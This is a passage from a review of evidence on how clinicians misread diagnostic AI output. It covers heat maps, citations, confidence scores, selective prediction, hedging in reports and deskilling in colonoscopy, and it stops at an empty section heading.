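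A scan with one marked finding may also contain others that the software missed. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* reports on software that analysed 126 scans of a phantom, a physical model that stands in for a patient. The software missed every aneurysm on 9 scans, and on some others it marked one aneurysm but missed another. The partly marked scans still counted as successes for a sorting tool, because they would have moved up the queue, but a radiologist who took the marks for a complete list would have missed an aneurysm.

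### A heat map taken for the location of disease

A heat map colours the parts of an image that, by some calculation, most influenced the model's answer. A clinician who takes the red area for the site of a tumour is mistaking information about the model for information about the patient.

Many heat maps locate findings poorly. For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 heat maps that a conventional method had produced from three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. This was one radiologist's opinion, in a paper that promotes a rival method. However, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites other studies in which heat maps located findings less accurately than radiologists did. It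 also notes that some methods produce nearly the same map after researchers replace the model's learned parameters with random numbers. Maps from those methods can reveal little about what the model has learned.

According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, heat maps sometimes highlight surgical staples, pen marks or scanner artefacts that happened to accompany disease in the training images. Such a map can still be useful, because a clinician who understands that it describes the model may take it as a reason to distrust the diagnosis.

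A heat map over the right area can give false reassurance. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) explains that the map may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or the way software prepared it, without showing what the model used. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested heat maps from models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They hid small patches of each image, one at a time, to see which changed the answer, compared the results with the heat maps, and called the maps "reassuring but not faithful".

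Some marks do show location reliably. Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed 120 mammograms with cancer that both of their models had scored in the top 5%. In all but one of these mammograms, each model had marked the right place in at least one view. One of the models displays its marks as heat maps, so a radiologist cannot tell from appearance alone whether a coloured patch reliably shows where a lesion is.

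Users mix up different kinds of visual explanation. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of AI that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, participants saw two kinds. Those who found one useful tended to find the other useful too, and they used the two names interchangeably in their comments.

### A citation or a fluent explanation taken for proof

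A language model can support its answer with reasons and references, but even a genuine, relevant reference may not show that the answer is right for a particular patient. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case about treatment rather than diagnosis. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma has a racing heart. The standard first treatment is adenosine, but it can dangerously narrow the airways of people with asthma. A model that recommended adenosine could cite a real guideline, and a doctor who checked only that the guideline named the drug would miss the danger.

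Physicians value such references. Yan and colleagues had three physicians compare a model's reasoning with and without access to literature search and other tools. The physicians preferred the reasoning with tools in 265 of 315 cases, and citations were the main reason in 119 of these.

Fluent prose can have a similar effect. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports interviews in which 17 of 22 participants worried about AI that is wrong but sounds certain. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually detectable, partly because the doctor sounds unsure. The interviews do not measure how often AI makes errors while sounding certain.

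### Citations in a study of dermatology

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured what physicians do with citations. Their assistant, CORA, searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gave an answer with the passages it had used. The study had 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. Each question had three steps:

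1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The researchers asked physicians to rate only the passages, whether or not they believed the answer. They withheld the sources' names and did not disclose that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

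Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and one did worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

On the whole, a supportive citation was a good sign. Where at least two of three physicians agreed that a citation supported the answer, CORA was right on 92.9% of questions, compared with 65.8% of the rest. It was therefore sensible to give citations some weight, but physicians also did so when CORA was wrong:

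| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

In reliance terms, the bottom row shows relative self-reliance. It was 64.6% overall, but this average combines physicians who nearly always resisted wrong advice with others who usually gave in to it.

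A physician who rates a passage as sufficient support for a wrong answer has probably taken it to prove more than it does. The passage may be about the right disease or drug but lack the detail needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues go further and claim that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, but that seems too strong because a textbook can be out of date.

The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because the 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. A more serious problem is that the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. The physicians rated the passages themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who found the wrong answer plausible from the start might have rated its citations generously and then switched, even if the citations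 had no influence on her. Every participant saw citations, so nobody knows how they would have responded to the same answers without any. Some of the gain in accuracy may also have come from looking at the question a second time.

### Trials that assigned explanations at random

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an early randomised test of heat maps. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' respiratory failure. Half saw AI predictions with heat maps and half saw predictions alone. For some patients, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

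Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The small advantage of heat maps with the biased models could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from slight harm to an improvement of about 7 points.

The researchers had tried to make the bias obvious. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions. Participants may have ignored the maps, or seen them without realising that a bright patch over bone was a warning. The trial cannot distinguish these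 possibilities. It was also an online survey, and specialists who know more about such maps might have done better.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations. In the study, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 published cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

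| Format | Accuracy of the AI's top diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists who gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. But radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, so it did not clearly make them better at spotting errors. Those who saw the list of five diagnoses followed wrong diagnoses more often, perhaps because the list looked complete. That would be another misunderstanding, since GPT-4 had listed only the most likely diagnoses.

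There was also no sign that flawed reasoning put off radiologists in the step-by-step group. When the model's diagnosis was right, they followed it in 94.0% of cases where the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% where it did not, though they may simply have recognised the right diagnosis. The model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so this group received better advice. The format's advantage remained after statistical adjustment for the accuracy of the advice, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. That comparison left out many of the cases in which the format could have mattered most.

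### Whether explanations protect or persuade

Some argue that explanations protect clinicians by letting them check the grounds for the AI's advice. According to the University of Michigan, this is why the FDA's guidance to developers calls for explainable AI. The opposing argument is that an explanation makes advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives a good example of protection against misunderstanding, in a case study of clinicians who assess infants' risk of cerebral palsy from video. The clinicians wanted something they could compare with their own judgement, rather than the technical details of the AI that the developers had expected them to want. The developers therefore had the system show which parts of a video indicated higher risk. When it gave one infant a risk of 8%, a clinician and her colleague went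 straight to the 30 seconds responsible for that result and watched them again. Pointing clinicians to a clip they can rewatch is hard to misunderstand, although the study does not show that they caught more errors this way.

The numerical evidence for protection is weaker. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with heat maps that closely matched the lesions. They had already read the same images without the maps, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. In the study by Yan and colleagues, physicians ranked the tool-using model's answer first in about 95% of the cases where it was right and 24% of those where it was wrong. Without tools, the same model's answer was ranked first in 47% of the cases where it was right and 27% of those where it was wrong. The visible searches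 and sources may have helped physicians to recognise good answers more than to reject bad ones. However, physicians had to rank one of three answers first even if all three were wrong, so ranking an answer first does not mean they would have acted on it.

Chanda and colleagues cite two experiments on how explanations persuade. In one, heat maps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. In the other, randomly chosen citations raised trust among non-experts. Clinicians may not notice such effects, so their reports that an explanation helped are weak evidence that it did. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, found that the type of explanation changed physicians' diagnostic performance and trust even when they were unaware of it. The 220 physicians in that study read chest X-rays with AI that either pointed to an area of the image or showed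 similar images from earlier patients (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*). Spitzer and colleagues also found that radiologists rated all three formats in their study about equally helpful, although results differed between formats.

An explanation that merely makes clinicians more willing to follow advice can still improve the average result if the advice is mostly right. When a citation seemed supportive, the physicians in the dermatology study gained 93 correct answers from CORA and lost 15 correct answers of their own. An explanation protects the patients for whom the advice is wrong only if it looks different in those cases and the clinician recognises the difference. The heat maps in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues did look different, but clinicians did not act on this. A citation on the right topic looks much the same whether the advice is right or wrong,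 until someone reads it closely.

Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn when a search has found little, indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. A check alone may not be enough, because their participants had to rate every cited passage before they could revise, and 15 of the 23 who saw apparent support for a wrong answer still abandoned a correct one.

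## How uncertainty gets lost between AI and clinician

A clinician can check an AI's doubtful advice more carefully only if she knows it is doubtful. In a hypothetical case, software estimates a 30% chance of a bleed on a brain scan. Its makers set it to flag scans only at 50% or above, so it doesn't flag this one. The radiologist sees a faint patch, is somewhat reassured by the missing flag, and writes "no definite bleed". The emergency physician reads this as "no bleed" and sends the patient home. Nobody wrote anything false, but neither doctor saw the 30% estimate.

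### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. To check it, a hospital can group past scans by the probability that the software gave them and count the bleeds in each group. These figures are invented:

| Probability given by the software | Scans | Scans with a bleed | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
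| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |

This program is well calibrated at 10% and 50% but overconfident at 90%. A radiologist who takes the 90% literally expects 10 false alarms in that group but gets 30.

A program can be well calibrated without being useful. If 1% of patients have a disease, a program that gives every patient a 1% probability is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help a clinician distinguish patients who are ill from those who aren't.

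### The same flag at 1% and 20% prevalence

What a flag means also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 90% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged patient has the disease:

P(disease, given a flag) = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

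At 1% prevalence this is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. At 20% prevalence it is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. The same result in numbers of patients:

| Per 10,000 patients | 1% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 1,800 |
| False flags | 495 | 400 |
| Chance that a flagged patient has the disease | 15% | 82% |
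| Chance that an unflagged patient has the disease | 0.1% | 2.6% |

The lower figure is realistic for breast screening. The review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that 0.64% to 1.22% of the screening examinations in its datasets involved cancer. A prevalence of 20% might occur in a clinic for patients with suspicious symptoms. A doctor who learned to trust the AI's flag in such a clinic would trust it far too much in a screening programme.

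Probabilities have the same problem. Suppose a program calibrated at 20% prevalence estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of disease. For a patient with the same findings in a population with 1% prevalence, the correct figure would be about 14%. Both calculations assume that the disease looks the same in the two groups, which is often untrue because tumours that cause symptoms tend to be larger.

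### Three questions about uncertainty

A clinician may need to know how often the software is wrong overall, how uncertain its result is for this patient, and whether this patient resembles those in its training data. Sensitivity and specificity measure overall errors. A calibrated probability expresses the uncertainty for this patient, but it is reliable only for patients like those on whom the developers checked it.

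Suppose a program that detects 95% of brain bleeds estimates a 2% chance of a bleed on a patient's scan. The patient had brain surgery last week, and the training data contained no scans taken so soon after surgery. Both figures may be correct for ordinary patients and still be almost useless for this one. A low probability doesn't show that a scan is unusual, but a separate check could compare the scan with the training data and warn the clinician.

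A small study of blood-cell images, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), shows why an uncertainty score for the individual case isn't enough. Five medical experts saw a model's predictions with uncertainty scores, and then explanations of where the uncertainty came from. The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence when the model was right and its uncertainty was low, and to lower it when the model was wrong and its uncertainty was high. When the model was wrong but its uncertainty was low, the effect was mixed, and some experts became more confident in the wrong answer.

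Users also differ in what they want to know. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports interviews about chest X-ray software in which radiologists emphasised cues they could act on in the current case. AI experts also wanted information about the training data and the system's limitations.

### From the estimate to the screen

Software often discards part of its estimate before showing a clinician the result. The German breast-screening software computes scores between 0 and 1, but the radiologist sees only a "normal" tag, an alert or neither. A mammogram that just misses the "normal" threshold looks the same on the worklist as one that almost triggers an alert.

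A number on the screen may not be a probability, as with the mammogram scores discussed earlier. In a study of hospital patients described below, the researchers rescaled the AI's outputs so that 50 marked the cut-off for each disease. They had chosen cut-offs at which the model would label 31% of patients positive for pneumonia but only 8% for chronic lung disease. A score just above 50 therefore meant that the output had just crossed the cut-off, not that the patient had an even chance of having the disease.

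Language models express confidence in words that may not reflect how likely the answer is to be right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Those models are now old, but newer ones have a related weakness. Succi, whose team tested language models on clinical reasoning, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the models were often much better at naming a final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities open. A physician who sees one firm diagnosis can't tell whether another was nearly as likely.

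Developers can train models to recognise uncertainty and test whether they do. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen et al., 2026) describes ConfiDx, a model that another team trained to recognise when a patient's data are too limited for a definite diagnosis. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on a radiology benchmark that deducts points for confident errors and gives zero for "I don't know". Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, but Claude Fable 5 scored best after deductions for confident errors. A hospital that chooses software by accuracy alone could therefore pick a model that is confidently wrong more often than a less accurate one.

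### How clinicians respond to confidence scores

The largest of the experiments on displayed confidence is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities for various diseases, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged by agreement with a panel of five specialists. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own estimates towards them, but on average became no more accurate. Their accuracy rose when the AI's probabilities were confident and fell when they were uncertain.

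Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. By their analysis, giving good advice too little weight wastes some of its value but can't make the reader's decisions worse, whereas counting the same evidence twice can. For example, a radiologist who has already taken a faint shadow into account may become more suspicious when the AI reports a middling probability based on the same shadow. The experiment had no group that saw only yes-or-no advice, so it can't show whether probabilities are better or worse than that.

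Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 breast-care clinicians to judge ultrasound images, first alone and then with increasingly detailed AI output. The AI was right about 81% of the time. Compared with advice that had no confidence score, a score below 90% lowered trust by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, reduced agreement with the AI and lengthened decisions. Some of the delay may have come from difficult images, which are likely to receive lower confidence scores.

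According to the paper's abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance. The data only weakly support this. Trust rose by 0.10 points, which could be due to chance (P = 0.17). Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high scores and by 8.7 points with low scores. The paper reports the smaller drop as significant and the larger one as far from significant, which is odd enough to suggest a reporting error. All participants also saw the displays in the same order.

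*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of pill checking rather than diagnosis. Thirty pharmacists decided whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw a histogram of the model's predicted probabilities, which showed its uncertainty.

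| Situation | Correct with plain advice | Correct with histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Right pills, AI says accept | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI says reject | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right pills, AI says reject | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pills, AI says accept | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Lester and colleagues call the histogram a safeguard, mainly because of the last row. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. Each group therefore made 30 decisions, and the gap is 25 correct rejections against 23. Overall, pharmacists were right in 93.1% of decisions with the histogram and 94.2% with plain advice. They were faster with the histogram in all four situations.

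Verbal hedges can also make people doubt right and wrong answers alike. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment outside medicine in which hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. As for numerical ranges, a randomised study registered at UCSF is designed to test whether 95% confidence intervals around an AI's predictions help clinicians who assess patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

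AI output can also reduce the clinician's own doubt. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's results. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence rating in 19.2%, usually raising it. A second look alone might also have made residents more confident, and the study had no comparison group that reassessed the mammograms without AI.

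### An AI that withholds uncertain advice

If clinicians handle doubtful advice badly, one remedy is selective prediction, in which the AI gives advice only when it is likely to be right and otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues for this because clinicians have to verify every suggestion and may find a confident wrong one hard to dismiss. In an early experiment with people, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) found that withholding advice could reduce the harm from inaccurate AI in a wildlife conservation task.

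Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, assuming that when the AI withholds its advice, clinicians decide just as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, the condition used in the team's earlier heat-map trial. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each disease had its own treatment.

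Every clinician handled nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to see a version that withheld some. Three of the six cases included at least one prediction that was usually wrong. In the selective version, the message "the model defers to you" replaced these predictions, while predictions for the patient's other possible diseases stayed visible. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and deliberately made the system imperfect, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct.

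For the diseases where the AI's prediction was usually wrong, the results were:

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (treated without the disease) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (not treated despite the disease) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. Withholding them recovered 5 of those points, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The paper tested each AI group only against decisions made without AI, so the 5-point difference between the AI groups is less certain than the 12-point drop.

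Withholding brought false positives back to normal but did not reduce false negatives, which were 11 points more common than without any AI and about as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment in this condition, so a gain in average accuracy could still leave patients worse off.

False negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably. The study was also an online survey. A real system would withhold less accurately because it would not have the correct diagnoses to work from.

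### How silence becomes a message

Before seeing the AI cases, clinicians in the selective group had to confirm that a withheld prediction meant the patient "may or may not" have the disease. Many may still have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible predictions drew attention to the other diseases. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a blank for pneumonia can already explain the patient's breathlessness, and may look less hard for a second cause.

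In routine use, the absence of a flag or tag can be informative, but its meaning depends on the system. When software flags only suspicious scans, an unflagged scan is less likely than average to show disease. The German software also tags normal scans, so a scan without a tag can be more likely than average to show disease. Based on figures from Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists found cancer in about 0.1 per 1,000 women whose mammograms were tagged "normal" and about 16 per 1,000 of the others, including those that triggered an alert. A radiologist who treated a missing tag as uninformative would be ignoring a useful warning.

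Some of the German radiologists did respond to the missing tag, but in a way the study had not planned. They read the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. They could no longer receive the AI's alerts in that software.

Even so, radiologists using this selective system found more cancers. After statistical adjustment, they found 6.7 per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled no more women for further tests. The study was not randomised, but it suggests that withholding advice need not cause the false negatives seen in the respiratory experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that the German software has a safety-net alert, while the respiratory system left a blank and had no such safeguard.

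An explicit negative result can also be persuasive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of routine use, found that radiologists accepted the AI's negative results for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, more readily than its positive ones. This may be reasonable because most scans show no clot, but the clots that the AI misses then get less scrutiny.

### From the report to the next clinician

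The next doctor usually gets a report, not the AI's score. Clinicians often add doubt when preparing that report. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied software that drafts medical notes from recorded consultations, comparing 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the versions clinicians signed. In the passages clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained hedging where there had been none, and 3,135 lost all of it. The most common substitution was "possibly" in place of "likely".

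The drafts may have sounded too certain, because doctors speak more plainly to patients than they write to colleagues. But the study counted words, so it could not check whether the final wording matched what the clinician believed. Its list of hedges included "or" and "if", so some of the changes may have been only grammatical.

Clinicians also hedge for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. The next doctor to read "cannot rule out a bleed" can't tell whether it reflects a faint patch on the scan, a doubtful AI score or a habit of caution. If such phrases appear in most reports, she may stop noticing them.

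A report can also pair a correct finding with a recommendation distorted by the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast images alongside wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate, an error that a colleague who checked only the category would miss.

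### Whether to show more uncertainty

Clinicians can't allow for an AI's uncertainty if they never see it, which is the argument for showing them more of it. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends confidence measures for this reason, but adds that their effect on trainees needs a long-term study.

Possible delay is a weak reason not to show clinicians the AI's uncertainty. The breast-care clinicians took longer over low-confidence advice, but extra time on a doubtful case may be worthwhile. The pharmacists were faster with the histogram. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed the AI's outlines of diseased areas in an average of 38.6 seconds with an uncertainty display and 45.2 seconds without it. They also trusted the outlines more with the display, although this does not show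 that they judged the outlines better.

A more serious objection is that clinicians use the information poorly. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues saw exact probabilities but did no better on average. When the AI recommended accepting a bottle, pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected it more often than those who saw only the advice, whether or not the AI was right. Even a clinician who interprets the score correctly may have no better answer than the AI's. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which confidence scores did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

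On this evidence, showing clinicians a confidence score is unlikely to help much by itself. It is more likely to help if the score is calibrated for the hospital's own patients and if a low score leads to a step that adds information, such as another test or a second reader. Without such a step, a clinician who sees a score of 55% on a doubtful image learns only that the case is hard, which she may already know.

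## Changes in skill, habit and responsibility after introduction

When a hospital first installs diagnostic AI, its clinicians have learned to work without it and still expect it to make mistakes. A few years later, some may be out of practice, some may have stopped checking its output closely, and the newest may never have worked without it. Managers may also have set workloads on the assumption that the AI saves time. Single-session experiments can't detect these hazards, and a risk analysis done only before installation can easily miss them.

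### Lost skill and lapsed attention

A clinician who misses more disease without AI than she did before she started using it may have lost the ability to find it, which researchers call deskilling. Or she may still have the ability but look less carefully. If she does as well as ever when she knows it is a test, the problem is probably attention. Her attention may recover soon after she starts working without AI again, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

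Checking becomes routine because it rarely finds anything. In an invented example, a radiologist reads 50 unflagged brain scans a day, and one in 500 contains a bleed that the software missed. Even if she checks every scan perfectly, she finds such a bleed only about once every ten working days. If she starts to check less carefully, she may not notice any difference, because a patient whose bleed she missed may come back days later to a different doctor.

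### Detection rates in Polish colonoscopy clinics

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

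*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

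| | Before introduction | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The main comparison is observational, even though days with AI were chosen at random, because it is between two periods and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or busier days could have lowered the detection rate. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't show whether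 they hurried. The rate also fell furthest at the two centres where it had been highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The detection rate with AI on was 25.3%, but it should have been above the earlier 28.4% if the software helped and only unaided detection had suffered. The difference from the earlier period was not significant after adjustment. A change in patients or pace would explain why both rates were lower. Alternatively, the doctors' own detection may have declined so much that the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that, if so, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because their control groups include doctors whose unaided work has already deteriorated.

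If the effect is real, lapsed attention seems a more likely cause than lost skill, since these doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and the change appeared within months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

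Detection of advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). These growths are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate decline. The researchers called the work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to published letters, and Sánchez also treats the evidence on skill loss as an early signal.

### A contrary result from Norway

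Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
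| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group got significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors appear to have kept part of their gain, but this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination.

The trial is good evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but not against a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. They had also gained well over a year's experience since the first phase, which could have hidden a loss.

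The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once the AI is gone. An effect caused by lapsed attention would fade in this way. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and some doctors disliked its alert sound. If they paid little attention to the AI, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

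### Staff who never learned without AI

A before-and-after study can't detect the loss of a skill that someone never had. Even the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the trial did not test what happens when trainees have AI from their first day. The AI raised these doctors' detection rate while it was on, but they showed no measurable improvement once it was off, which suggests that its marks helped them find polyps without teaching them to find polyps on their own.

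In one of the letters about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that trainees may learn to look for the AI's marks instead of searching the bowel wall systematically. They would then miss the kinds of growths that the software detects poorly. The letter recommends regular sessions with the AI off and separate tests of unaided competence. To find out whether trainees need these measures, researchers would have to compare people who trained with AI to people who trained without it, which becomes harder as hospitals without AI become rarer.

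### Workloads that leave no time to check

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support cut the number of mammogram readings by 44%. A hospital that makes such a reduction can give radiologists more time for difficult images, employ fewer radiologists, or give each radiologist more images to read.

Suppose a radiologist has five hours to read 60 scans, five minutes each (these figures are invented). AI saves her a minute per scan, so her manager increases the list to 75. On a day when the software produces six doubtful flags that each need five extra minutes, she is half an hour short and has to take the time from other scans. If the software is down, she is 75 minutes short. These shortfalls can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and the workload still looks manageable on an average day.

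The hazard can grow without any further change to the software. Once the longer list is normal, a radiologist who checks thoroughly looks slow compared with colleagues who don't. The evidence for this is indirect. The Polish centres became much busier just as they introduced the AI, but the suspended screening programme caused the increase, and the study could not separate the effects of workload from those of AI.

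### The clinician as safeguard and defendant

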